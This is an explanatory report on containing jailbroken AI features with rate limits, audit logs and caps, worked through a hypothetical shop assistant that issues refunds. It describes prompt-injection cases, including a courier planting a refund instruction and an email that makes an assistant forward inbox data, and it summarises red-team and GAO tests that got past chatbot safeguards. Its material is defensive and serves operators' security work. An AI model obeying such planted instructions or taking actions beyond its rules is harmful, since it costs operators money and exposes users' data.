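# Rate limits and audit logs as containment for jailbroken AI features

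## What can limits and logs do once a jailbreak has worked?

Companies build large language models, programs that generate text in reply to text, into a growing range of products. These models answer questions in a bank's chat window, draft letters in an office program or book trips for users. An *AI feature* is a product function in which a language model answers users or acts for them. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the feature and is responsible for it. Most operators do not train a model themselves. They pay a *provider*, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, to use one, usually through an API, an interface that lets the operator's software send text to the model and receive the reply.

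A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply. A *session* is one continuous conversation whose earlier turns remain in the model's input, so what a user wrote ten messages ago can affect the next answer.

Every AI feature has rules. The provider trains the model to refuse certain requests, and the operator adds written instructions about what the feature is for. A *jailbreak* is user input that gets the model to break those rules. *Prompt injection* has a similar result, but the model follows instructions that somebody has hidden in material it reads, such as a document or a web page. The user may not know this has happened.

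An operator can use rate limits and audit logs to prepare for what happens after a jailbreak works, though neither changes how the model responds to the jailbreak itself. A *rate limit* caps how much a user may do in a given time, measured in messages, text, money or actions. An *audit log* records who used the feature, what text the model received, what it answered and what it did.

### A shop with a support assistant

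A hypothetical online shop has a support assistant that looks up orders and can issue refunds of up to $50 each. The shop is the operator, and it rents the model from a provider. To issue a refund, the model produces a *tool call*, a request to another system, here the shop's payment software, which pays the customer.

The shop's written instructions restrict refunds to goods that arrived damaged or never arrived. The payment software enforces the $50 ceiling, rejecting any larger request whatever the model sends. A customer who jailbreaks the assistant can get past the written instructions, because only the model applies them, and collect a refund on a parcel that arrived in perfect order. The customer still cannot get $500 in a single refund, but the ceiling does not limit how many $50 refunds they can collect.

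Prompt injection could do the same damage without a dishonest customer. If the assistant reads delivery notes written by outside couriers, a courier could plant an instruction in one to issue a refund, and the refund would appear in the log under the name of a customer who had only asked where the parcel was.

### Prevention and containment

*Prevention* covers the measures meant to stop a jailbreak from working, which are the model's training and the filters that screen incoming messages and outgoing answers. *Containment* covers the measures that limit the harm after a safeguard has failed, including rate limits, audit logs and the shop's $50 ceiling.

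In 2024, Microsoft advised developers to "assume that any generative AI model could be susceptible to jailbreaking" and to limit the damage that a successful jailbreak can do. It called this a zero-trust approach, a term from network security for designs in which no component is trusted by default. Part of the reasoning was that a language model can produce different outputs from the same input, so one refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse an identical message later.

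Microsoft also argued that the severity of an incident depends on its consequences, not on the jailbreak itself. The incident is limited if only the user who asked for the harmful text can see it, and more severe if the jailbreak sets off automated actions or puts content in front of other people. A customer could get the shop's assistant to write something obscene and embarrass the shop with a screenshot, or get it to issue refunds and take the shop's money. The refunds are possible only because the shop, not the model's provider, chose to connect the model to its payment software.

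### Does the assumption still hold?

Providers have spent heavily on prevention since 2024, so Microsoft's advice may now be too pessimistic. The most systematic recent test is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 by FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley. The team collected 67 attack components, mostly from public sources, and combined them in 1,500 ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester assembled the other 500 by hand. The team then used the providers' APIs to test the combinations with harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

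A combination counted as a *universal jailbreak* only if it drew usable harmful answers to at least 75 percent of the 72 requests in one domain. An attacker could therefore use it repeatedly.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
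| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |

In at least one domain, 77 percent of the tester's hand-made combinations worked against Grok 4.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, puts the cost for Grok's weakest domain, cyberattacks, at $24. The dollar figures assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would pay. Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also yielded no universal jailbreak.

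Choice of provider is probably the most effective preventive step open to most operators, but even those who rent one of the four models with a clean result still need containment. Timm and colleagues tested only fixed attacks. They left out methods that adjust an attack to the model's replies, which take more resources to run but can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Their automatic grader also missed about 24 percent of the true jailbreaks in a hand-labelled sample, while wrongly flagging only about 2 percent of the failures, so the counts are more likely too low than too high. If the 1,000 random combinations are treated as a simple random sample, finding no jailbreaks is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent. At that rate, roughly 300,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations would work.

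Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within days the US government restricted it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, as AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reported. The model returned to users worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had dealt with that jailbreak, and FAR.AI tested it about two weeks later. The clean result therefore comes from a model that somebody had jailbroken the month before. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the time of GPT-5, Davies reported that his team, which tests safeguards with most of the leading labs, had found jailbreaks in every frontier model it examined, though finding them had become far harder.

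FAR.AI tested requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues observe that developers have put the most safeguarding effort into bioweapons and offensive hacking, and they infer that weakness there probably means weakness elsewhere. A further difficulty for an operator like the shop is that strength in those areas does not imply strength elsewhere. A model can be very hard to jailbreak on nerve agents and still grant a refund for an undamaged parcel, because the refund rule is a sentence in the shop's instructions and the provider has built no filter around it.

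In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, using them as a customer would. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, investigators asked two of the platforms for help with an explosive device and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. Every platform's safeguards responded at some point, by refusing, removing text or suspending an account. The investigators got past these safeguards with what GAO calls common techniques, and in under 12 hours each platform had supplied information that GAO, after consulting experts, judged usable in an attack.

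The test was small. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported that GAO ran it once per platform, assigned the scenarios at random and did not disclose which platform gave which result, so nobody can use it to rank the four companies. All four say they have strengthened their safeguards since. According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), the companies also objected that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have turned up the same material. That is a fair objection to claims about how much danger the chatbots add, and GAO itself says the information was not new, only assembled in hours instead of weeks or months. But the objection doesn't weaken the narrower finding that matters to an operator, which is that a patient user got four different products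 to break their rules.

Anthropic also works from Microsoft's assumption. It told GAO that it "designs safeguards on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated", as quoted in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

### From the first attempt to the reconstruction

Suppose that at eight in the evening a customer of the shop starts asking the assistant for a refund on goods that arrived intact (*attempts*). The assistant turns down most of the requests, but at 8:40 one message works and the payment software sends $50 (*first success*). The customer now knows what to write and repeats it on other orders (*exploitation*). At nine the next morning a bookkeeper notices the run of refunds (*detection*), and at 9:20 the shop blocks the account (*cut-off*). The shop then works out what the assistant did for this customer, which refunds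 were improper and whether the customer also saw other people's orders (*reconstruction*).

Two intervals are worth measuring. The *cut-off time* runs from the first successful jailbreak until the operator stops the user, here 12 hours and 40 minutes. The *reconstruction time* runs from naming a user to having an account, backed by evidence, of what the model did for that user. Limits and logs affect different parts of this sequence.

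| Step | What a rate limit does | What an audit log does |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Slows them, if it counts messages | Records them, including the refusals |
| First success | Nothing | Fixes the time at which the harm began |
| Exploitation | Caps what the user can take | Records each answer and action |
| Detection | Can raise an alarm when a user reaches the cap | Supplies the material for a review |
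| Cut-off | Holds the harm down until it comes | Shows which account to block |
| Reconstruction | Keeps the number of turns to read small | Supplies the evidence |

A rate limit is useful because it works even on users nobody suspects. If the shop had allowed each customer two refunds a day, it would have lost little more even if the bookkeeper had started work later. But the limit would also apply to an honest customer who needed three refunds for plates broken in three separate orders. An audit log stops nothing by itself. It shortens the cut-off time only if a person or a program reads it during the incident. Otherwise, it becomes useful only after the block.

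The GAO test shows several of these steps in real products. Usage limits hindered the investigators' attempts. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on GAO's full report, writes that they began on free accounts and later paid for upgraded plans on Claude, Gemini and Grok to get higher limits. A cap that any customer can pay to raise will slow a casual user more than a determined one. Paying may also have helped the investigators get around moderation. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that paid US accounts have their own moderation rules, and Raw Story reports that the company described such accounts as lower risk.

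Detection came late or had no effect. The refusals show that the safeguards detected something during the attempts, but the sessions continued. One company suspended the investigators' account, but according to Brinsa, it did so only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and GAO could not establish whether that was enforcement or a fault. Deleting a conversation from the user's screen does little to contain a jailbreak, because the user has already read it. An operator that also deletes its own copy can no longer reconstruct what happened.

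The test also suggests why detection is hard. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and judged that three fell short of its policies. That left more than 99 percent of the answers acceptable, yet GAO still obtained usable information. A monitor that grades each answer separately would have had three chances to raise an alarm, while one that checks the whole session could have detected a long series of refusals and renewed requests, a pattern that honest customers seldom produce.

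How much harm a limit can prevent depends on the kind of harm. In GAO's scenarios the harm came from information, and once a platform had displayed the last missing piece, capping further messages could not undo the disclosure. Only a limit tight enough to end the attempts before the first success would have helped. A limit is more useful to the shop because its assistant has to send a new tool call for every refund. The payment software can count those calls and stop them at the cap, even if a customer has found a jailbreak that works every time.

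## How much damage can a jailbroken user do under a limit?

Once the shop's customer has a message that works, the loss depends on how fast the limit lets the customer repeat it and how long the shop takes to block the account. The shop sets the limit and can estimate the blocking time, so it can work out the worst case in advance. But it needs to know how its software counts messages, because the common methods let through different numbers of messages under the same stated limit.

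### Three ways to count

A *fixed window* divides time into equal blocks and counts each user's messages in each block. Suppose the shop allows ten messages an hour, in blocks that begin on the hour. Once a customer has sent ten, the software rejects further messages until the next full hour, when the count resets to zero. A customer can therefore send ten messages at 8:59 and ten more at 9:00, or 20 messages in about a minute, without exceeding the limit in either block.

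Scrimba, an online coding school, tested this *boundary burst* on a fixed window with a limit of 100, and 200 requests got through. An attacker can produce the burst on purpose by watching when the allowance resets to learn the length of the window. Voloboev objects in *Biased* that the usual warning assumes windows tied to the calendar, which his own rate-limiting software does not use. A window can instead open with the user's first message. That makes an accidental burst less likely, but a customer could still open the window with one message at 8:00, send the other nine at 8:59, and send ten more when the next window opens at 9:00. That is 19 messages in about a minute, compared with 20 under calendar windows.

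Fixed windows remain popular because they store only a count and a timestamp for each user. An operator that uses them can set the limit at half the largest burst it could tolerate.

A *sliding window* covers a set length of time before each new message, instead of a fixed block. In the exact version, which Scrimba's *Sliding window algorithms* explains, the software stores the time of every message it accepts and counts those that fall inside the window. A message at 9:00 would fail because the window would start at 8:00 and include the ten messages from 8:59. The customer would have to wait until 9:59.

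Storing the time of every request takes memory, so many systems estimate the count from two fixed windows. antirez's *Rate Limiting Patterns* gives the example of a user who sent 70 requests in the previous minute and has sent 20 in the current one, with 30 percent of the current minute gone. The last 60 seconds include 70 percent of the previous minute, so the estimate is 20 + 0.7 × 70 = 69. This assumes the earlier requests were evenly spread, which they may not be, but the error is usually small. In Scrimba's test, the exact method let through 100 requests and the estimate let through 101.

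A *token bucket* allows bursts up to a chosen size. Each user has an imaginary bucket that holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens an hour. Each message uses one token, and if the bucket is empty, the software rejects the message or makes it wait. Tokens that arrive when the bucket is full are lost, so a user who sends nothing for weeks still has at most *b* tokens.

Suppose the shop sets *b* at 20 and *r* at 10 an hour. A customer who has not written for a while can send 20 messages quickly and then one every six minutes. After two hours without messages, the bucket is full again. This suits conversation, where people send several short messages and then stop.

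The tokens in a bucket are permissions to send something. They are unrelated to the tokens that a language model reads and writes, which are words or pieces of words and are called "text tokens" below. A system can use both. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company's API uses a token bucket to enforce limits measured partly in text tokens per minute.

### From a limit to a maximum loss

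The token bucket gives a simple bound on what a user can do during the cut-off time, *T*. When the jailbreak first works, the bucket holds at most *b* tokens, and during the time *T* it gains at most *rT* more. Every message uses up one token, so the user can send at most

*b* + *rT*

messages, counting the successful one. Loyola University Chicago's *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, proves the same result for data sent over a network. Course notes from Emory University add that the sender reaches the maximum only by starting with a full bucket. A customer who has just spent 40 minutes on failed attempts will usually have less.

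If no message can do more than *h* dollars of harm and the attacker controls *n* accounts, the total damage is at most

*n* × *h* × (*b* + *rT*).

At the shop, *h* is $50 if each message produces at most one refund. For one account with a burst of 20 and a refill rate of 10 an hour, the worst cases are as follows.

| Cut-off time | Most messages | Most the shop can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20 | $1,000 |
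| 6 hours | 80 | $4,000 |
| 12 hours 40 minutes | 146 | $7,300 |
| 72 hours | 740 | $37,000 |

The third row is the incident described earlier. The last row is roughly what would happen if the jailbreak worked on a Friday evening and nobody looked until Monday. Each hour of delay costs up to $500, and even an almost immediate block doesn't prevent the loss of the $1,000 that the burst allows. The table assumes that the payment software checks only the $50 ceiling. If it also refused a second refund on the same order, the customer would run out of orders long before reaching $37,000.

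A burst at the boundary of a fixed window adds at most one extra allowance, which makes little difference over 72 hours but a large one if the operator reacts within minutes or if each permitted action can do a lot of damage.

If a limit applies to each account, the total a user can send is multiplied by the number of accounts they control. The same is true of network traffic. According to a chapter from Loyola University Chicago, *N* senders who each obey a limit can together send *N* times as much, though their combined burst reaches its full size only if they all burst at the same moment. Independent customers rarely do that, but one person with five accounts can arrange it.

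Many limits in use come from a different calculation. Polito (2026), in *Your chat bot needs a better rate limit strategy*, describes a chatbot whose users all share one OpenAI allowance, so a single busy user can stop the service for everybody. Polito proposes keeping part of the organisation's allowance in reserve and dividing the rest by the expected number of simultaneous users. If the allowance is 125 requests a minute, a fifth is held back and ten users are expected, each user gets ten requests a minute. *How to rate limit AI features and avoid surprise costs*, a guide from the web-hosting company Netlify, suggests 30 requests a minute for each visitor to a public chatbot.

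These settings protect the service from overload and excessive bills, but they do little to contain a jailbreak. At 30 messages a minute, the customer could send 22,800 messages during the shop's 12 hours and 40 minutes, enough for $1.14 million in refunds. Netlify's basic rules also cannot enforce a daily limit, because their longest window is three minutes.

An operator can instead start from the loss it is willing to accept. If the shop can tolerate losing $1,000 per account and expects to need 12 hours to react, *b* + 12*r* must be at most 20 refunds. A burst (*b*) of eight and a refill rate (*r*) of one an hour would meet that requirement. This limit on refunds would inconvenience almost nobody, but the same limit on messages would make the assistant close to useless, since an ordinary complaint can take eight messages.

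The shop could also set the payment software to approve only three refunds per customer per day. The customer could then take at most $150 a day, however many messages the assistant accepted. Over 72 hours the loss would be $450 instead of $37,000.

The loss depends on how the shop counts refunds. If the three-refund allowance resets at midnight, the customer in the example can take three refunds before midnight and three after, totaling $300 by the time the shop blocks the account at 9:20. If the limit instead covers the previous 24 hours, the loss is limited to $150.

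A shop that has to limit messages, perhaps because the assistant's harmful output is text, can require every message to satisfy two buckets. Loyola University Chicago describes this arrangement, in which one bucket limits the short-term peak and the other limits the long-term average. If the shop adds a second bucket that holds 30 tokens and gains one an hour, a customer can still send about 30 messages in the first hour, but the maximum falls from 80 to 36 over six hours and from 740 to 102 over 72 hours.

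### When a session limit adds anything

Some operators also limit the number of messages in one session, after which the user has to start a new conversation. This does not change the daily total, so it can reduce the damage only if the jailbreak depends on the user's earlier messages in the same conversation.

*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) tested four language models in August and September 2025 and observed that instructions given early in a conversation could persist across turns and take effect later, in response to something harmless. A new session removes those instructions, so the user has to enter them again.

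Suppose a jailbreak takes eight set-up messages in each session, which produce nothing useful, and every message after that works. With a limit of 100 messages a day and 20 per session, the user gets 12 useful messages in each of five sessions, or 60 a day. With a limit of ten per session, the user gets two useful messages in each of ten sessions, or 20 a day. With a limit of eight per session, the set-up fills every session and the user gets no useful messages.

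| Set-up needed in each session | No session limit | 20 messages | 10 messages | 8 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 messages | 92 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 messages | 96 | 80 | 60 | 48 |
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

*Useful messages a day, under a daily limit of 100*

A session limit greatly reduces the damage only when the session is barely longer than the set-up needed for the jailbreak. The operator doesn't know how long that set-up is, and a user who finds a shorter one can do most of the damage the limit had prevented. If the jailbreak works from the first message, the limit doesn't reduce the damage at all, though it may still affect the odds of finding a jailbreak.

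A session limit is also weaker if the feature remembers users between conversations, because a summary saved from one session and read at the start of the next may carry the jailbreak across. The limit also means that honest customers with long problems have to explain them again in a new session.

### What the limit should count

The figure of $50 per message holds only if each message produces at most one refund. An *agent* can issue several refunds per message because its model works through a task in many steps, calling tools and reading the results before choosing the next step. A customer who has jailbroken a refund agent could ask it to refund everything they bought that year. A message limit would count that request as one message, even if the payment software received 40 tool calls.

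An agent task can use far more text tokens than a chat. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models as programming agents on 500 real software problems, four times each. On average, a task used about 1,200 times as many text tokens as a multi-turn conversation about code. Most were input tokens, since the agent feeds the growing history of its work back into the model at every step. Agent turns also vary widely in duration. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, the typical turn in the company's programming agent, Claude Code, lasted about 45 seconds, while by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand exceeded 45 minutes.

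The amount of work also can't be predicted from the request. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases used up to 30 times as many text tokens. The models' predictions of their own consumption were also inaccurate and consistently too low, so an operator can't safely rely on an agent's estimate to set its allowance.

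An operator can put the cap on something closer to the harm.

| What the operator counts | What the cap bounds | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | How often a user can ask | One message that sets off many actions |
| Text tokens | How much the model reads and writes | A short exchange that ends in a costly action |
| Spending on the model | The operator's bill from the provider | Losses elsewhere, such as refunds |
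| Tool calls | How many actions the model can take | One call with a very large effect |
| Value of actions | Money paid out or records disclosed | Harm that has no obvious price |

A spending cap is the right choice when the harm is the bill, for example when customers use the shop's assistant as a free general-purpose chatbot. It does almost nothing to limit refunds, because a $50 refund may need only a few sentences of text. A limit on steps can't replace a spending cap, because one step can use thousands of text tokens and another very few, as Microsoft points out in a 2026 account of TokenOps, its system for controlling what agents spend.

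Limits on harm done through tools should apply to the tools themselves. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, recommends limiting how many undesirable actions can take place in a given period. OWASP says this reduces the damage and gives operators more time to notice the actions through monitoring, but does not prevent them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than its job requires, rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's 2026 list.

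Limiting the total value of refunds is often better than limiting their number. A limit of three refunds a day, each up to $50, allows the same maximum loss as a limit of $150 a day, but it can block honest customers. Someone refunded separately for six broken $8 cups would exceed the three-refund limit but use only $48 of the $150. For a tool that looks up customers, the equivalent is to limit the number of records returned, since a single query might return one record or the whole customer list.

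The provider's own limits apply to the operator as a whole, so they don't restrict individual customers. Anthropic counts requests, input text tokens and output text tokens separately, and it also caps monthly spending, at $500 for its lowest standard tier. The lowest standard limits allow 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Fable 5.2, and all of them could come from one of the shop's customers. When the operator reaches the monthly cap, its access normally stops until the next month. The cap therefore limits the shop's bill, but one abusive customer could use it up and leave every other customer without an assistant.

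### Where and when the software counts

The bound *b* + *rT* also assumes that the software counts every message or action before letting it through. Polito's example code checks the user's counter, sends the request to the model and adds to the counter only after the reply. That order makes sense because the number of text tokens in a reply isn't known until the model has written it. But a user who has used 9,900 of 10,000 text tokens still passes the check, and the next reply may use far more than the remaining 100. Several messages sent at the same moment can also pass, because none has yet raised the counter.

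The fix is to reserve the allowance first and correct it later. Anthropic estimates the input at the start of a request and adjusts the figure while the request runs. Microsoft's system can calculate the most the next call could take from the allowance and refuse the call if that exceeds what is left. Refunds are easier because the amount is known in advance. The payment software can subtract it from the customer's allowance before paying and restore it if the payment fails.

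Microsoft found another fault in its own test system, where two agents worked on one task under a $2 budget. Each agent counted only its own spending, so together they could spend $4 and still pass every check. The engineers fixed this by having both agents read and write one shared record. The shop would have the same problem if its chat assistant and its telephone assistant each allowed three refunds a day, because a customer could use both to collect six. The refund counter should be in the payment software, which every refund has to pass through.

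It also matters where in a process the cap sits. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that make AI systems do excessive work. It notes that a single request of ordinary size can trigger a disproportionate amount of computation, so it passes filters that count requests. The survey also distinguishes caps on the work that enters a compute-heavy stage from caps on the results that leave it. If the shop lets its agent run any number of database searches and then shortens the answer to 200 words, it has limited what the customer reads but not how much work the searches take.

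To contain disclosure, the shop should limit the records that the database returns to the model, because that is where the data leaves the protected system. A limit on the model's answer comes too late if the model has already read thousands of records and can send them elsewhere through another tool.

### Harm that a single answer can do

These calculations suit harm that accumulates, such as improper refunds, unwanted emails, false bookings and the cost of running the model. Each action does a little damage, so stopping the user after 10 actions leaves less damage than stopping them after 100.

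Other harm takes only one message. An assistant might reveal an administrator's password, delete a shared folder or, as in GAO's scenarios, supply the last missing piece of an attack plan. In these cases, *h* in the formula is the entire loss. A rate limit can't rule out this kind of harm, because any limit that leaves the feature usable has to allow at least one message.

OWASP's example shows how easily damage that takes many actions gets confused with damage that takes only one. An assistant that summarises a person's email can also send messages. A malicious incoming email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. OWASP mentions a rate limit on sending as a way to reduce the damage. That would work well against an assistant sending spam, but it would do much less here because a single email can carry a great deal of sensitive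 information. OWASP's other suggestions fit this case better: give the assistant a tool that can only read, give it read-only access to the mailbox, or have the user press "send" on every message.

An operator can sometimes make each action smaller, so that serious harm takes many calls instead of one. The shop's $50 ceiling on refunds does this. Without it, one call could refund $5,000, and a limit of three calls a day would do little to contain the loss. A database tool that returns one customer's orders at a time has the same effect, because copying the whole list then takes thousands of calls, which a rate limit can stop.

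A delay can help when an action can be reversed for a while. If the payment software holds each refund for 24 hours, the shop can cancel every improper refund from the previous 24 hours when it blocks the customer. The shop would lose nothing in the incident that took 12 hours and 40 minutes. Honest customers would wait an extra day for their money, which most would probably accept. A delay cannot take back leaked information, so the operator has to prevent the leak or never give the model the information.

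### Caps compared with detectors

The alternative to counting is a *detector*, a program that judges whether a message, an answer or an action is harmful. Detectors make mistakes. FAR.AI's grader missed about a quarter of true jailbreaks on average, but an attacker who finds wording that a detector misses can keep using it, so the miss rate for that attacker may be close to 100 percent.

A cap appears not to have this weakness, because it counts every refund regardless of what the customer wrote or why the model agreed. Microsoft keeps language models out of the part of its system that enforces budgets, reasoning that whatever is being controlled should not decide whether to stop itself.

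The argument is right that wording can't defeat a counter, but it leaves out ordinary software faults that can. A boundary burst, two separate counters or a late update all let a user exceed the cap without persuading the model. An engineer can test for these faults by sending 200 requests across a boundary, and a repair should keep working whatever attackers write. A detector offers no comparable assurance, because nobody can test it on every message a future attacker might send.

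A cap also can't reliably tell dishonest customers from honest ones, because it permits all misuse below the limit. A customer who takes three improper refunds a day will collect $4,500 in 30 days without reaching the cap. The bound depends on *T*, and a cap does not by itself shorten *T*.

The cap also blocks honest people who use the feature heavily. Suppose that in one month 50 honest customers need more than three refunds in a day and five customers are cheating. The cap then inconveniences ten honest customers for every cheat it stops. Gu and colleagues warn that caps on work reduce usefulness and fairness.

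The shop can estimate in advance how many customers the limit will affect by counting how many past customers would have reached it. It can also soften the effect by sending the fourth request to an employee instead of rejecting it. Employees would then do 55 short reviews a month, and the five cheats would have to persuade one of them.

Netlify suggests monitoring the share of requests that the limit rejects. More than 5 percent may mean the limit is too tight for legitimate use, and less than 0.1 percent may mean it is too loose to catch abuse. The upper threshold is a sensible warning, but the lower one could mislead an operator who wants containment, because a refund cap that holds the loss to $150 a day is effective even if honest customers almost never reach it.

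How fair a limit is to users depends on what it counts. Bai and colleagues found that agents used more text tokens on 6.7 percent of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes than on the average problem expected to take over an hour. A cap on text tokens will therefore stop some people with modest requests because the agent worked inefficiently. Whether a customer reaches a cap on the value of refunds depends much more on what they asked for.

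A limit on an agent does not have to stop it suddenly. Microsoft's system first switches to a cheaper model or tells the agent to answer with what it already has, and halts the task only if that fails. In 27 trials, the share of tasks that finished successfully within budget rose from 67 to 96 percent, and the average cost fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents. The comparison somewhat overstates the system's benefit, because the other runs had no enforced budget. It also concerns agents that waste money by accident. An agent efficiently issuing improper refunds would stay well within its budget, and Microsoft acknowledges that a cost cap does not detect wrong answers.

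A weak monitor becomes much more useful when a cap limits losses while the operator reacts. Suppose a monitor has a 20 percent chance of flagging each improper $50 refund, and the shop needs 12 hours to act on an alarm. On average, the alarm comes at the fifth refund, when the shop has lost $250. If the customer can continue at ten refunds an hour, the next 12 hours cost another $6,000. With a cap of three refunds a day, they cost at most $150. These figures assume that the monitor's chance of catching each refund is independent of the others. If the customer has found wording that the monitor always misses, the shop keeps losing up to $150 a day until somebody notices in another way.

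## Do message limits make a jailbreak harder to find?

The shop's worst-case losses are calculated for a customer who already has a message that works. The customer has to find that message first, and a message limit restricts how many they can try in a day. How much this helps depends mainly on how likely each attempt is to succeed.

Suppose every attempt has the same probability *p* of getting past the assistant's rules, and no attempt affects the next. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success within *k* attempts is

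1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If *p* is 1 percent, allowing 10 attempts instead of 100 cuts the customer's chance of success from 63 to about 10 percent. But a daily limit resets, so a customer who makes ten attempts a day reaches 100 attempts in ten days and 300 in a month, when the chance of success is 95 percent. A limit of 50 messages a day allows 1,500 attempts in a month. To keep the chance of success below 5 percent over that month, *p* would have to be at most about one in 30,000, and the limit would hardly be necessary for a model that reliable.

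A limit on each session does even less against these attempts, because ten separate messages have the same chance of success whether the customer sends them in one session or ten.

Attempts by different people also add up. If 100 customers each try ten messages and *p* is 0.1 percent, the chance that at least one customer succeeds is 63 percent. A customer who succeeds can then tell the others what to write.

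### When some requests are harder than others

Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer within a stated number of attempts. This average can rise much more slowly than the formula suggests. If one request has a 10 percent chance per attempt and another has a 0.1 percent chance, their average success rate is 33 percent after 10 attempts, 55 percent after 100 and 82 percent after 1,000. If both had the average chance of about 5 percent, the rate would already exceed 99 percent after 100 attempts. The easy request succeeds early, so later gains depend on the hard one.

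When many requests differ in difficulty, their combined results can follow a *power law*, in which multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor always has the same proportional effect. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests, using earlier data from models including Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. Each individual request followed the formula above, but the negative logarithm of the average success rate across all requests fell approximately as *ak*^−*b*, where *k* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are constants for a given model and type of attack.

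Once most requests have succeeded, that logarithm roughly equals the share that still fails. If *b* is 0.5, the attacker then needs 100 times as many attempts to cut that share to a tenth.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the power law appears only if there are enough very hard requests. The density of requests with single-attempt success chance *p* must behave like *p*^(*b* − 1) as *p* approaches zero. Llama 3 8B, a small model, had no such group of very hard requests. Every request succeeded within the permitted attempts, and the model's average success rate rose faster than a power law.

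This regularity makes forecasts possible. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. The average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The paper also found that one attack could do worse than another on the first attempt but overtake it by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single attempts may be wrong for an operator whose limit allows 15.

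*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that there is a clean power law. In Biroli's model, very hard requests are rarer than a power law requires, and the exponent *b* slowly increases with the number of attempts. If so, a forecast that keeps *b* fixed would underestimate a very persistent attacker. Biroli fitted the model to at most 100 variations of each request and successfully predicted results for up to 10,000.

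The tests covered five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and mostly altered the models' internal inputs, which a customer of a hosted product can't do. The disagreement matters for forecasting thousands of attempts, but it hardly affects a choice between limits of 10 and 50. The shop's customer also wants just one improper refund, rather than answers to a list of 159 requests, so the relevant *p* is the one for that request.

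### What counts as a success

Published success rates also depend on who or what grades the answers. In an October study, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, without any jailbreak. When they sent each request once, none of their three grading methods counted any answer as a success. They then asked for 100 answers to each request, using a common default setting that makes the answers vary.

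A keyword check, which looks only for refusal phrases, counted all 50 requests as successes. A second language model, which also graded how specific and convincing each answer was, counted half of them as successes. A trained classifier counted 80 percent, and an informal manual review counted about 42 percent. Some answers that passed the keyword check were incoherent text containing words from the request.

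The chance of at least one grading error grows with the number of attempts, just as the chance of a successful jailbreak does. If a grader wrongly accepts 1 percent of worthless answers, and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one out of 100 such answers about 63 percent of the time. A very high success rate after many attempts may therefore be partly due to grading errors. Even so, the lower figures show a real weakness in this model, because repetition alone produced harmful answers to requests that it had refused the first time.

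An operator can't use the 100 percent or the 50 percent to choose a limit, because both describe 100 attempts on an old model. The shop can measure the chance of success after ten attempts on its own feature, and it has an unusually reliable way to judge each attempt, which is to check whether the payment software received an order to pay. A test program connected to a copy of that software could send an improper refund request thousands of times without paying anyone.

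The test has to be large. If 100 attempts produce no refund, the true chance per attempt could still be about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 26 percent. To show that this chance is no more than about 1 percent, the shop would need roughly 3,000 attempts without a refund. Even that result would apply only to the wordings tested.

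### Attackers who learn from refusals

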